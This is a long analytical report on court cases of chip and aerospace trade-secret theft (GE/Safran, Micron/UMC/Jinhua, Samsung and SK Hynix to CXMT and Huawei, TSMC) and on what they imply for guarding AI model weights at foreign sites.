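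The FBI wanted the meeting held in a country that would arrest Xu. It thought France was unlikely to agree, but Belgium did. Xu had flown to Amsterdam and was reluctant to leave the Netherlands, because visiting another country without his superiors' approval would count as serious misconduct. The engineer replied that his boss expected him at an Easter lunch in Brussels, and Xu gave in. On 1 April 2018 Belgian police arrested Xu and a colleague near the coffee shop chosen for the meeting. Xu was carrying $7,000 in envelopes, blank memory cards and an empty hard drive. Soon afterwards someone remotely wiped one of the four phones the two men were carrying.

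Belgium handed Xu over that October. The U.S. Department of Justice said in its announcement, *Chinese Intelligence Officer Charged with Economic Espionage Involving Theft of Trade Secrets*, that GE's cooperation and internal controls had protected the company's information. The cooperation clearly worked, since GE had approved every document that reached Xu after November 2017.

The praise for internal controls is harder to assess. The engineer copied restricted files to his own computer and gave an unapproved talk in China, and security staff did not question him until about five months after he returned. GE may have detected the download through its monitoring and alerted the FBI, but neither has said so publicly. On the known facts, GE and the police stopped Xu from getting more, but only after the engineer had taken risks with the information he had.

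This kind of cooperation needs a friendly police force near the suspect. The FBI could question the engineer at his office in Cincinnati, search his home and offer him a deal. French investigators helped the Americans build the Safran case, as the U.S. Department of Justice acknowledged, but they could not arrest anyone in Suzhou, where the police answered to the same government as Xu. In a 2016 recording, Xu told a professor that his leadership wanted material on the American F-22 fighter and "You can't get it by sitting at home," but he had not needed to leave his own province to infiltrate Safran.

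### What the jury decided

On 5 November 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu on all four counts. Two were for trying to steal GE's composite fan technology, charged as both attempted theft of trade secrets and attempted economic espionage, which is theft intended to benefit a foreign government. The other two were for conspiring to commit the same crimes between 2013 and 2018. Prosecutors supported the conspiracy counts with evidence about Safran, Honeywell and Boeing as well as GE.

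Xu's lawyers argued on appeal that some jurors might have convicted him because of the Safran hacking and others because of GE. Davis replied that the jurors had to agree that a conspiracy existed, that Xu knowingly joined it and that some member had acted on it, but did not have to agree on which act. The verdict therefore establishes that Xu conspired to steal aviation secrets and tried to steal GE's. The jury also heard evidence that he had the Safran laptop infected, but the verdict does not specifically establish that he did.

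The case against the others is even weaker. Tian, Gu, the two officers and the hackers have had no chance to answer the charges in court, and Xu's lawyers defended only Xu. *US court convicts Chinese intelligence agent of economic espionage*, an AFP report carried by Space War in November 2021, noted that police had arrested none of the ten. The Times described Tian's case as still pending in 2023.

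At trial, Xu argued that the FBI had tricked him and that he had only wanted to arrange an academic exchange. The appeals court found this hard to reconcile with his false name, his cover story for Europe and his warning to the engineer not to send sensitive material from a GE email account. China called the charges against Xu "made out of thin air" and American accusations of economic espionage "slanderous".

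The judge sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison on 16 November 2022. The sentence depended partly on how much financial harm Xu had intended, which was hard to estimate because he never obtained the technology. GE put the cost of developing one engine at $107 million. The judge instead assumed that a Chinese rival would take one per cent of GE's commercial engine business for a single year, a loss of about $50 million. The appeals court called this method conservative and upheld the conviction and sentence in July 2024. Its amended opinion that August, *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (Davis, 2024), left both in place.

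### Ji Chaoqun's list of names

Xu gave Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese citizen studying in Chicago, part of the job of identifying engineers worth approaching. He registered Ji as an overseas agent of the ministry in January 2014. Ji was to supply biographical information on possible recruits, including Chinese nationals working in the United States as engineers and scientists, some for defence contractors. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the 2018 criminal complaint mentioned eight people. The department later raised the number to at least nine.

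Ji gathered background reports on them and sent the reports to Xu. The work required no access to any company's network, so an employer would have had little chance of noticing it. Frontier AI researchers would probably be easy to profile the same way, since many publish under their own names.

Ji also hoped to become an insider. In 2016 he enlisted in the US Army Reserve through a programme for foreigners with valuable skills. He falsely stated in his application that he had had no contact with a foreign government in the previous seven years, and he again concealed his link to Xu when an Army officer interviewed him. In 2018 he told an undercover agent that he planned to become a citizen, obtain a security clearance and apply to the CIA, the FBI or NASA. He wanted a cybersecurity job at one of these agencies because it would give him access to all its databases, according to the U.S. Department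 of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Eight Years for Acting within the United States*.

Ji's plan was ambitious and he was a long way from achieving it, but the job he chose resembles the one Gu held in Suzhou. Both jobs were attractive because people who protect a system get wide access to it.

In September 2022 a jury in Chicago convicted Ji of acting as an unregistered agent of China, conspiring to do so and lying to the Army. It acquitted him on two counts of wire fraud, the U.S. Department of Justice reported. The judge sentenced him to eight years in January 2023. No jury has ruled on the allegations against Tian and Gu.

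### The prisoner exchange

In *Executive Grant of Clemency*, President Biden (2024) commuted Xu's sentence to time served, saying this was in the national interest. He granted Ji the same terms. Both men had to leave the United States, not return, and give up the right to challenge their convictions, which still stand. PolitiFact dates the commutations to 22 November 2024 and the prisoner exchange to 27 November.

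In return, China freed three Americans, Mark Swidan, Kai Li and John Leung. The United States also released a third Chinese prisoner, whose crime was unrelated to espionage, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*. The Associated Press' *What the U.S. gave to China for release of 3 imprisoned Americans* (2024) reported China's announcement that the United States had been holding its citizens for "political purposes".

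Xu had spent a little over six and a half years in custody, about a third of his sentence. His lawyers had argued in 2022 that punishing one officer harshly would not deter China from stealing technology. The exchange strengthens their argument, because an officer caught abroad can now hope that his government will trade for him. An officer who recruits staff at a foreign company's site in his own country runs even less risk, as long as he stays there.

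## Micron: files taken from a subsidiary in Taiwan

Safran could not count on the police in Suzhou, but the authorities in Taiwan were willing to act when Micron, an American memory-chip maker, lost its secrets there. In 2015 and 2016 two engineers left Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary with confidential files and joined a Taiwanese chipmaker, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC). UMC was developing memory chips with Fujian Jinhua, a company owned by the Chinese state. Investigators in Taiwan searched UMC's offices, and courts there convicted both engineers. American prosecutors tried but failed to prove that Jinhua was also guilty.

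### What Micron had to lose

Dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, is a computer's working memory, which holds the data the processor is using. Each cell stores one bit as a tiny electric charge, which leaks away so quickly that the chip must renew it many times a second. Textbooks explain the principle, but making billions of these cells cheaply and reliably is hard, and manufacturers learn to do it through years of expensive trial and error.

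The engineers took the results of that work. According to *UMC and its high-ranking employees were found guilty* (2020), a law blog's summary of the Taiwanese judgment, the material included chemical compositions, debugging data and the model of equipment used at each stage of production. It also included design rules, which set the sizes and spacings allowed in a chip's layout. A rival could use the material to avoid many failed experiments, but only if it had a chip factory.

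Micron was the only DRAM maker based in the United States and supplied 20 to 25 per cent of a world market worth nearly $50 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage* (2018). China had publicly made DRAM a national economic priority. The Chinese government founded Jinhua in February 2016 solely to design and make DRAM, and funded it entirely.

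UMC (2018) played down the value of the technology, saying that it was already a few generations old when the project began and that UMC had made DRAM itself from 1996 to 2010. But Jinhua had agreed to provide up to $300 million for the project, so an older process was evidently worth a lot to a company that had none. Last year's weights might likewise be valuable to a thief without a frontier model of its own.

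### How the files left

Stephen Chen was president of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary until July 2015, when he resigned and almost immediately joined UMC as a senior executive. He led UMC's negotiations with Jinhua, and Taiwan's government approved the resulting agreement. The two companies would share the technology UMC developed, and Jinhua would mass-produce the chips. American prosecutors said Chen recruited many people from his old company, including the engineers J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang.

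Ho had copied DRAM files from Micron's internal server to a personal hard drive, and he kept them when he resigned on 15 October 2015. Three weeks later he joined UMC and copied them to his new work laptop. Wang copied files while he still worked for Micron and uploaded them to his Google Drive account in April 2016. US prosecutors said he took more than 900 files. After moving to UMC, he downloaded them to his phone and work laptop, and in July and August he gave Micron's process parameters to UMC's engineers.

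In departing-employee copying, someone with authorised access copies files before or around a move to another employer. Ho and Wang took this route and did not need malware, false names or an intelligence officer's help. The copying was within reach of the ordinary insiders whom RAND places at level 3, regardless of who stood to benefit.

It is unclear how many safeguards Micron had in place against the two men. In a January 2024 order, Taiwan Intellectual Property and Commercial Court's *113年度刑秘聲字第1號* (2024), the judges noted that Micron graded its confidential files, banned USB storage devices and used remote monitoring to detect leaks, but they did not record when Micron had introduced these measures. If the measures were already in force in 2015 and 2016, they did not stop either man. A ban on USB devices alone would not have prevented uploads to a personal cloud account.

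### How UMC's managers hid the files

After UMC's IT department found Micron's material on Ho's work computer, Chen approved two laptops that were not connected to the company's network, so that staff could use the material without the IT department noticing. UMC admitted this when it pleaded guilty in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*. The Taiwanese trial court also found that a UMC general manager named Chen, presumably the same man, had broken company rules by unlocking the USB port on Ho's laptop.

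UMC (2020) attributed part of the misconduct to a manager who had come from Micron, evidently Chen, and dated his actions to December 2015. If this date refers to the laptops, the IT department discovered Ho's files about four months before Wang uploaded his. A warning to Micron then might have prevented the second theft, but Micron was relying on a competitor's staff to give it, and one executive was able to bypass them.

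When Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide papers, USB drives, a phone and a laptop. The investigators recovered only one of the two off-network laptops, because someone had reformatted the other's hard drive and hidden it. They still found a large volume of Micron's data on the engineers' devices, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Air Freight News. Neither of the Justice Department's announcements explained what first alerted Micron or the investigators. Chen became president of Jinhua in the month of the searches.

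### The verdicts in Taiwan

Prosecutors in Taichung charged UMC on 31 August 2017, and the city's district court gave its verdict on 12 June 2020. It sentenced Ho to five and a half years in prison and Wang to four and a half. Their supervisor at UMC, Rong Le-tien, received six and a half years because the court found that he had told Wang to use Micron's data. The court also fined each of the three NT$4 million to NT$6 million and fined UMC NT$100 million, or about $3.4 million.

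Taiwanese law sets heavier penalties for stealing trade secrets with the aim of using them in mainland China. The district court decided that all three men had this aim, partly because Ho was drawing salaries from UMC and Jinhua at the same time. It did not need to find that the secrets had reached Jinhua. According to UMC, the court saw no evidence that they had, and therefore refused the prosecutors' request to confiscate $700 million from the company.

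On 27 January 2022 the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court set aside the verdict and acquitted Rong. It reduced Ho's sentence to one year and Wang's to six months, and put both men on probation, with fines of NT$1 million each and community service. It also cut UMC's fine to NT$20 million and gave the company two years' probation, which ended on 27 January 2024, according to UMC's annual accounts.

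Micron helped bring about this leniency. On 26 November 2021 it settled its worldwide disputes with UMC in return for a single undisclosed payment, which UMC did not expect to affect its finances significantly, the Taipei Times (2021) reported. Micron then withdrew its complaint as far as the law allowed and took no position on lenient sentences for the remaining offences. The judges took the settlement into account, along with the engineers' guilty pleas and clean records, according to TIPLO's *UMC handed TWD20 million for trade secrets theft lawsuit launched by Micron* (2022).

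Rong's acquittal was not final. The Taiwan Intellectual Property and Commercial Court's *113年度刑智聲字第33號* (2024) shows that he was still a defendant in a retrial in November 2024. The order barred him and his lawyers from copying certain evidence. UMC had requested this to protect its own DRAM design rules. It is unclear whether the retrial has since ended.

### UMC's guilty plea

A federal grand jury in San Francisco indicted UMC, Jinhua, Chen, Ho and Wang in September 2018, and the Justice Department made the charges public on 1 November. Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese theft of trade secrets, the same day. UMC's lawyers recalled in an interview with Todd (2020), in *The Latham Team That Whittled DOJ's 'China Initiative' Case Against UMC Down*, that the government had said it was seeking up to $9 billion from the company.

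The case against UMC ended with a far smaller penalty. In late October 2020 the company admitted one offence, receiving and keeping a stolen trade secret, and accepted a $60 million fine. Prosecutors dropped the other charges against it, including conspiracy to commit economic espionage, and UMC promised to help them prosecute Jinhua.

UMC said that its top management had not known what Chen and the engineers were doing, and that it pleaded guilty because American law holds a company responsible for its employees' crimes. It acknowledged that Wang had put Micron's parameters into an early draft of its design rules, but said it later made great efforts to remove such material before giving Jinhua the first version of the process in September 2018. UMC had an obvious interest in saying this, and there appears to be no public independent check of what it delivered. The plea established that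 UMC had held a stolen secret, but not whether Jinhua had asked for or received one.

### Why the judge acquitted Jinhua

Jinhua fought the charges, and Judge Maxine Chesney heard the case without a jury. In closing arguments on 20 September 2023, prosecutors said that three Jinhua executives had conspired to steal Micron's technology, according to Law360's *USA v. United Microelectronics Corporation et al*. Chesney found the company not guilty on 27 February 2024, according to Reuters' *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations* (2024).

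The judge concluded that prosecutors had not proved that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, according to *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*, a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post. She announced the verdict orally and did not explain her reasons in the one-page written order, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024). She may have doubted that the secrets reached Jinhua, or that Jinhua's managers knew they were stolen, and either doubt would have been enough to acquit.

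The acquittal covered conspiracy to steal trade secrets as well as economic espionage. Only economic espionage requires proof that the accused intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The prosecution had therefore failed to tie the company to the theft, not just to prove Beijing's role. In August 2026, by contrast, another judge acquitted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage because the evidence did not show that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

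The public evidence against Jinhua is suggestive. Jinhua paid part of Ho's salary, made Chen its president in the same month that investigators searched UMC, and was the intended user of the finished process. Each fact has an innocent explanation, because UMC and Jinhua were openly working on a joint project that Ho belonged to and Chen had led. Even with UMC's cooperation, prosecutors do not seem to have had anything from Jinhua as direct as Xu's own messages and recordings, which investigators had in the jet-engine case.

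Calling the Micron case state espionage therefore goes further than the courts did. Ho and Wang stole the files, and UMC admitted possessing a stolen secret. No court has found that a state-owned company or the Chinese government directed the theft. The acquittal doesn't prove that neither was involved, because a judge must acquit if reasonable doubt remains. But state ownership and the government's wish for DRAM show only that China had a motive.

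A developer whose weights were stolen from a foreign site would probably face the same difficulty. It might use access records or a seized laptop to identify the technician who copied them, but never learn who had asked for them. The developer could still close the route the technician had used, but its government would find it harder to justify sanctions against a host state that denied involvement.

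### What the legal cases did for Micron

Micron needed Taiwan's help to get any criminal conviction of the people who took its files. The FBI investigated the case, but Taiwanese officers searched UMC, and the U.S. Department of Justice acknowledged their substantial assistance. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or mainland China, and Chen, Ho and Wang do not appear to have stood trial in an American court. Chinese memory-chip makers have also recruited engineers from Samsung and SK Hynix, but those companies can turn to the courts of their own country.

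Taiwan was a favourable place for such a case because its government was friendly to Washington and its chip industry depends on protecting customers' secrets. The engineers still ended up on probation. A developer should not expect a tougher outcome in a host state that is less friendly or has a stake in the accused company.

Legal action was also much slower than the chip project. UMC had handed over the first version of the chip process before the American indictment became public. The first convictions came almost five years after Ho left Micron, the settlement with UMC after six, and Jinhua's acquittal after more than eight. Chesney, who also oversaw Micron's civil suit against UMC, had left any compensation to be decided in that suit, so Micron's only known remedy from UMC was the settlement, whose terms were undisclosed. A frontier model would be long out of date by the time of such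 a verdict, and the thief would have had years to use it.

The United States could act faster by restricting Jinhua's purchases, which didn't require a conviction. In 2018 it put the company on a trade blacklist that cut it off from American components, software and technology. Such a restriction can hurt a chipmaker that still needs foreign equipment, but it would do less to someone who had stolen model weights and already owned enough chips to run them.

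Pursuing the case also exposed Micron to lawsuits in China. In January 2018, a month after Micron sued it in California, UMC filed patent suits in Fuzhou, the capital of Jinhua's home province, against Micron's Chinese subsidiaries. That July, a court there ordered the subsidiaries to stop making and selling the disputed products, according to UMC (2023). UMC's withdrawal of the suits did not become final until 28 March 2024.

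In May 2023 the Chinese government barred Micron's chips from critical infrastructure. The Daily Journal described this as retaliation for Jinhua's blacklisting, though the ban came more than four years later and may have had other causes. That December, after Jinhua's trial but before the verdict, Micron and Jinhua agreed to drop all their lawsuits against each other. Micron did not disclose the terms. Bloomberg Law's *Micron Settles IP Theft Lawsuit Amid Push to Repair Beijing Ties* (2023) reported that Micron was trying to repair relations with Beijing at the time. An AI developer that depended on a host state for customers or electricity might also prefer a quiet settlement to a public accusation.

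## Samsung and SK Hynix: engineers recruited by Chinese memory-chip makers

Unlike Micron, South Korea's two big memory-chip makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, had prosecutors at home to pursue former employees who took secrets to Chinese companies. In the largest case, an engineer allegedly copied Samsung's manufacturing recipe by hand into a notebook. Investigators learned of it six or seven years later, while looking into a different theft. An SK Hynix employee in Shanghai printed about 4,000 pages, and the company noticed within weeks.

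### The recruits

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) started in Hefei, China, in 2016 with heavy state funding. It wanted to make DRAM with an 18-nanometre process (smaller numbers refer to newer generations of manufacturing technology). Samsung became the first company to develop one that same year, after spending 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion).

Jeon, one of CXMT's first Korean recruits, joined Samsung from a technical high school in 1987 and later calculated the cost of equipping chip plants. After he left in 2015, an interpreter for CXMT's chief technology officer offered him similar work in Hefei, according to *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026), which draws on reporting by the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo.

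CXMT reportedly offered its Korean recruits at least double their old salaries after tax. Jeon allegedly received 2.9 billion won, about $2 million, over six years. Wccftech's *Former Samsung Engineer Gets 7 Years in Prison* reported that he received a signing bonus of 300 million won and stock options worth the same amount. Prosecutors say members of a later development team each earned 1.5 billion to 3 billion won over four to six years, three to five times what Samsung paid.

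In August 2016 Jeon and Kim, another former Samsung manager and CXMT's first head of development, presented an investment plan called Project Hefei to CXMT's executives. Prosecutors say the plan called for obtaining Samsung's recipe by September, hiring key Samsung engineers by October and producing wafers, the discs from which chips are cut, by August 2018. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap* took these details from a Korean report on leaked court documents. If they are accurate, CXMT planned to get the recipe before hiring the engineer who allegedly supplied it. Jeon says he only compiled figures on equipment spending and played a minor part in the presentation.

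CXMT tried to hide the recruiting. Executives referred to Samsung by a code name, "Yellow Mountain", and some Koreans joined through a fertiliser company that CXMT had set up. Jeon admitted in court that staff were told to assume that Samsung and South Korea's intelligence service were always nearby. Staff were to send four heart symbols on WeChat if they were arrested or stopped from travelling. Few lawful employers give their staff a code for reporting an arrest, though even a company that poaches a rival's engineers legally may want to keep it quiet.

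### Twelve pages in a notebook

CXMT needed a process recipe plan, a document that sets out every step in making a chip, in order, with the equipment and conditions for each. CXMT's Korean engineers first tried to reconstruct one from their collective memory, and Jeon said the result was poor.

In this account, the turning point was the arrival of Park, an engineer who had worked on Samsung's 18-nanometre process. Investigators concluded that in September 2016, before leaving Samsung, he had copied process information by hand onto twelve notebook pages. CXMT then quickly completed a plan of 615 steps and hardly changed their order afterwards. At a hearing in October 2026, prosecutors said that the plan had grown from 536 steps to 615 after CXMT hired a specialist in ion implantation, which alters silicon by firing charged atoms into it. The specialist may have been Park, but *'CXMT 유출 혐의'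 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (이, 2026) does not give a name.

Prosecutors say the copyist wrote by hand because Samsung controlled downloads and blocked cameras, according to domain-b's *South Korea indicts 10 in multi-trillion won chip espionage*. Knowledge that leaves in someone's memory or personal notes is called carried know-how. It defeats controls such as disabled USB ports, print logs and email filters because they detect or block the copying of files, and an engineer who reads a screen and takes notes copies no file. The access log shows only that an authorised person opened a document. A guard at the gate would have to read and understand the notebook to know that it mattered.

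An engineer's memory is even harder to control, because an employer cannot search it or take it back when the engineer resigns. Courts must also separate the employer's secrets from the general skill that an engineer may lawfully take to a new job. But the CXMT case suggests that memory has limits, since several experienced engineers apparently failed to produce a good recipe until Park arrived with his notes.

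A recipe can be taken this way because a few pages of settings can hold the results of years of experiments. An algorithmic insight might fit on one page. Model weights are far too large to write out, since a single terabyte would fill half a billion pages at 2,000 characters a page.

The notebook apparently left no trace that alerted Samsung. The theft was discovered because Kim had moved to another project, in which former employees of Korean equipment makers were developing a chipmaking furnace for a Chinese company. Investigators searching a server for stolen furnace designs found a presentation containing photographs of Samsung's recipe. After Kim's arrest, Park complained to Jeon that Kim had taken photographs despite being told not to.

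Kim kept the server at his home in Korea so that colleagues in China could reach the files without anyone carrying them through airport security. According to Bizhankook's *State secrets stacked away on a server bound for China*, a dramatised reconstruction of the case, the person who built the server later gave its contents to prosecutors. Writing the recipe out by hand had got it past Samsung's controls, but the group created evidence against itself by turning the material into files that were easier to share.

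### What CXMT gained

CXMT began mass-producing 18-nanometre DRAM in 2023, the first Chinese company to do so and the fourth in the world. Prosecutors found a 98.2 per cent match between its materials and Samsung's (VnExpress, *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*). They also allege that CXMT obtained DRAM technology from SK Hynix through a subcontractor in 2020. The authorities say the leak helped China develop high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI chips use (Reuters, in Pakistan Today, *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm*, 2026).

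CXMT's share of the DRAM market rose from 1 per cent in 2022 to 7.6 per cent in early 2026, making it the fourth-largest supplier. *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2026) attributes much of this to the time CXMT saved. It also mentions other help, including patents from the former German chipmaker Qimonda and recruits from Qimonda, Infineon, Micron and Taiwan's memory industry. Some of CXMT's growth would presumably have happened without Samsung's recipe.

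Prosecutors estimated that Samsung lost 5 trillion won (roughly $3.5 billion) in sales in 2024 alone. They expected the damage to the national economy to reach at least tens of trillions of won. These estimates are hard to check because they depend on what CXMT would have sold without the recipe. They also come from prosecutors who were arguing for heavy punishment.

Even with the notes, CXMT took about seven years to reach mass production, five years longer than the alleged plan. It still had to buy the machines and learn to run them.

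### The defendants' answers

Jeon denied the charges throughout his first trial. On 22 April 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to seven years in prison, finding that he had conspired with others and used Samsung's technology knowing it had leaked. On appeal he confessed and apologised to Samsung.

He testified that he had become certain of the recipe's origin in 2018, when CXMT spent 1.5 trillion won ordering a production line's equipment all at once. He argued that no company would do that without a recipe that was sure to work. He knew how chipmakers plan their spending, but his conclusion was an inference, and he did not claim to have seen anyone copy the recipe. He also said that he did not understand the 18-nanometre process, because his experience at Samsung had ended with the 40-nanometre generation.

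Jeon also changed his account of whether former Samsung engineers could reproduce the recipe from memory. At his first trial he said they could, and on appeal he said he thought this was impossible. His later version is more damaging to the other defendants, and he had a reason to offer it. When the Seoul High Court cut his sentence to five years on 22 October 2026, it gave him credit for testifying in other CXMT cases. The judges also accepted that he had not worked directly on development. Both sides had seven days to appeal to the Supreme Court, and it is unclear whether either did.

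Prosecutors had announced charges against ten people in December 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by 96.3 Jack FM. Most of the defendants other than Jeon say they did not know the recipe had come to CXMT illegally. They argue that former Samsung engineers developed the process from their combined experience and memory. The 98.2 per cent match would be hard to explain that way if it covers the detailed settings. But an engineer could have worked from a stolen recipe without knowing where it came from, so the match alone does not prove any individual's guilt. Park has not answered the allegations in court. He is in hiding in China, and Interpol has circulated a request for his arrest.

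Kim's case went through four rulings. The first court sentenced him to seven years but acquitted him of acquiring and disclosing some of the secrets. It reasoned that accomplices who exchange material to use it commit only the crime of using it. The appeals court upheld the acquittal and reduced the sentence to six years, partly because Kim had not directly taken part in leaking some of Samsung's core technology, according to the Miami Herald's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*.

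In January 2026 the Supreme Court overturned that reasoning. According to Yoon & Yang's *Korean Supreme Court Recognizes Separate Offenses of "Disclosure" and "Acquisition"* (2026), the court pointed out that people caught just before they used a secret might otherwise receive lighter sentences than people who had merely passed it around. At the retrial in April, the High Court sentenced Kim to six years and four months. The Supreme Court's ruling makes it easier for Korean prosecutors to punish the sharing of a stolen file even if they cannot prove that anyone used it.

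### The alleged copy factory

In a separate Korean case, prosecutors in Suwon charged a former Samsung executive in June 2023 with using Samsung's confidential designs to plan a copy of its chip factory in Xi'an, China. The executive had later held a senior post at Hynix. The designs allegedly included the plant's layout and specifications for its cleanrooms, where filtered air keeps dust off the chips. The factory was never built because the expected investor did not provide the money.

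The executive denied all the charges. His lawyer argued that cleanrooms follow public engineering standards and that an expert could work out a plant's layout from satellite images. It is unclear whether the court has reached a verdict. It is fair to question how much of a building's design is secret, but it would be much harder to question the secrecy of unpublished model weights.

### Printing at SK Hynix's Shanghai office

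A Chinese woman joined SK Hynix in 2013 to analyse faulty chip designs. From 2020 to 2022 she dealt with business customers at its Chinese branch. Huawei then offered her a job at reportedly four times her basic salary.

Before leaving, she printed 1,309 documents, about 4,000 pages. They covered a process for reducing current leakage in DRAM and included design specifications and test results. Most of the detail comes from Bizhankook's *Lured by a Sweet Job Offer…*, another dramatised reconstruction, which says she took the pages out of the Shanghai office in a shopping bag. The office had no security checkpoint, unlike the headquarters in Korea.

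SK Hynix banned storage devices and kept detailed records of what its staff printed. These measures did not prevent the theft, but they revealed it. The company's security staff noticed unusual activity and questioned the employee in July 2022, after she had returned to Korea to resign. She said she had printed the documents to study them for customers' questions and had shredded them immediately. The security team checked the Shanghai office but could not find the shredded paper. She flew to China three days after the interview and joined Huawei soon afterwards.

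The Shanghai office gave staff access to much the same secrets as headquarters but had weaker physical security. A developer could create a similar gap by storing weights in a foreign data centre with weaker guarding and searches than at home. The printing records partly made up for the gap because SK Hynix could review them from Korea. But by the time security staff acted on them, she had taken the printouts out of the building.

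Korean police could not arrest her for 21 months after she returned to China. They arrested her in April 2024, when she arrived on the Korean island of Jeju for a family holiday. A former colleague had reportedly assured her that all legal action was over.

In November 2024 a district court rejected her explanation about studying and sentenced her to 18 months in prison and a fine of 20 million won. The judges thought she might have taken the material to make herself more valuable to Huawei, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-SK hynix worker sentenced to 1.5 years in prison* (2024). On 7 May 2025 an appeals court raised the sentence to five years and the fine to 30 million won, stressing the technology's value and the danger to Korean industry, according to IANS's *Chinese ex-SK hynix worker sentenced to 5 years in prison*. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence that August, according to Bizhankook.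 None of the reports on the rulings mentions a finding that Huawei used the pages.

Another employee of SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiary printed and photographed documents in the same year. The employee, a Korean who worked with image sensors, the chips that capture pictures in phone cameras, had received a job offer from Huawei's chip subsidiary, HiSilicon. He quoted some of the confidential material in a CV he sent to a Chinese company. He admitted the charges, and SK Hynix recovered most of the material, according to The Express Tribune's *Former SK Hynix employee jailed for leaking information to a Chinese firm* (2026). In August 2026 the Seoul High Court upheld his 18-month sentence.

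The courts acquitted him of one charge, over hybrid bonding, a way of joining stacked chips. They decided that the technology did not meet the government's definition of an "advanced technology" (Baek, 2026, *Former SK Hanik Employee Who Stole Trade Secrets*). Korea's strictest industrial-secrets law depends on such definitions, which may not keep up with the industry. A developer considering a foreign site would want to know whether the host state's laws cover model weights specifically or treat them like any other trade secret.

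### Pay and stalled careers

Money and blocked careers recur in these cases, and none of the defendants is reported to have acted out of political conviction. The woman who went to Huawei had just missed a promotion, according to Bizhankook. Kim had lost his job and struggled to find another in Korea, and the appeals court took into account that he went to China to support his family, according to Asia Business Daily's *Use and Acquisition/Disclosure of Trade Secrets Constitute Separate Offenses*. The court that sentenced Jeon to seven years doubted whether Samsung had paid its staff enough for keeping its secrets, and counted this in his favour.

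The recruiters were companies with jobs to fill. CXMT needed engineers who would stay for years and make a factory work, so it offered them salaries and senior posts. The engineers did not have to sympathise with the Chinese government to accept. Their skills were also so specialised that someone whose career had stalled at one Korean chipmaker had few other potential employers, and some of those were in China.

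The court record probably overstates the role of money somewhat. Contracts and bank transfers are easier to show in court than private loyalty, and prosecutors in these cases did not need to prove loyalty. A defendant hoping for leniency would also rather cite a family to support than allegiance to another country. Still, the sums were large enough to explain the moves without any other motive.

Son and colleagues therefore want Korean companies to offer key researchers more shares and long-term bonuses, and a way to advance without becoming managers. They also propose work at universities and suppliers for older engineers, who might otherwise take their experience to a foreign competitor. They would let courts ban the use of leaked technology before prosecutors bring charges, because prison sentences cannot recover technology that a rival already uses. A Korean court order would be difficult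 to enforce against a factory in Hefei. Better pay and careers could help an AI developer keep its own researchers, but a technician who works for another company at a foreign data centre would not receive them.

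## TSMC and ASML: leaks to a supplier, to Russia and from an office in China

The engineers who left Samsung and SK Hynix joined Chinese companies that wanted to compete with their old employers, but Chen Li-ming left the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC for a Japanese supplier that wanted to sell TSMC more machines. He got TSMC's secrets by asking people who still worked there, and in April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced him to ten years in prison. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest chip patterns, has lost files to an engineer who helped someone in Russia and to an employee in China.

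### TSMC's 2-nanometre process

TSMC makes chips designed by other companies, including Nvidia and Apple. Its 2-nanometre manufacturing process entered volume production in late 2025. The number is a label for the generation of technology, not a measurement of any particular part of the chip.

The main change is in the transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. According to TSMC's annual report for 2025, this is the company's first process to use nanosheet transistors. In the older design, current flows through an upright silicon fin, and the gate, which turns the current on and off, covers three sides of the fin. In a nanosheet transistor, current flows through a stack of thin sheets and the gate surrounds each one, so less current leaks when the switch is off.

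To make the sheets, a factory lays down alternating layers of two materials and then removes one without damaging the other. This removal, called etching, must be extremely precise, and TSMC buys the machines for it from outside suppliers. A supplier whose machine qualifies for a step in the process may win large orders. The Taipei Times reported that five TSMC factories were due to begin volume production of 2-nanometre chips in 2026, and that the company expected capacity to grow by 70 per cent a year until 2028.

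### Requests to former colleagues

At TSMC, Chen worked in yield engineering, the effort to raise the share of chips that work. He then joined the marketing division of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, whose Japanese parent makes machines that coat, etch and clean silicon wafers. Between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). Prosecutors said he wanted Tokyo Electron to use the information to improve its etching machines and win more orders.

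In a former-colleague request, someone who has left a company persuades current staff to pass on material. Employers usually close a departing engineer's accounts, but that doesn't stop the engineer from asking former colleagues for help. Chen had advantages over an outside spy because he knew what information would be useful and who was likely to have it, and the people he asked already trusted him. The intelligence officer who wanted GE's engine secrets had to invent a false identity and pay for a trip to China to build that kind of trust.

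Two TSMC engineers, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, opened confidential files on laptops and let Chen Li-ming photograph the screens. Domino Theory, drawing on the court's summary of the facts, reported that Wu did this in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters in August 2023 and Ko at a private home in May 2025. A third employee, Chen Wei-chieh, began sending Chen Li-ming pictures of sensitive files in May 2024. He got into the company's database with an unsuspecting colleague's password.

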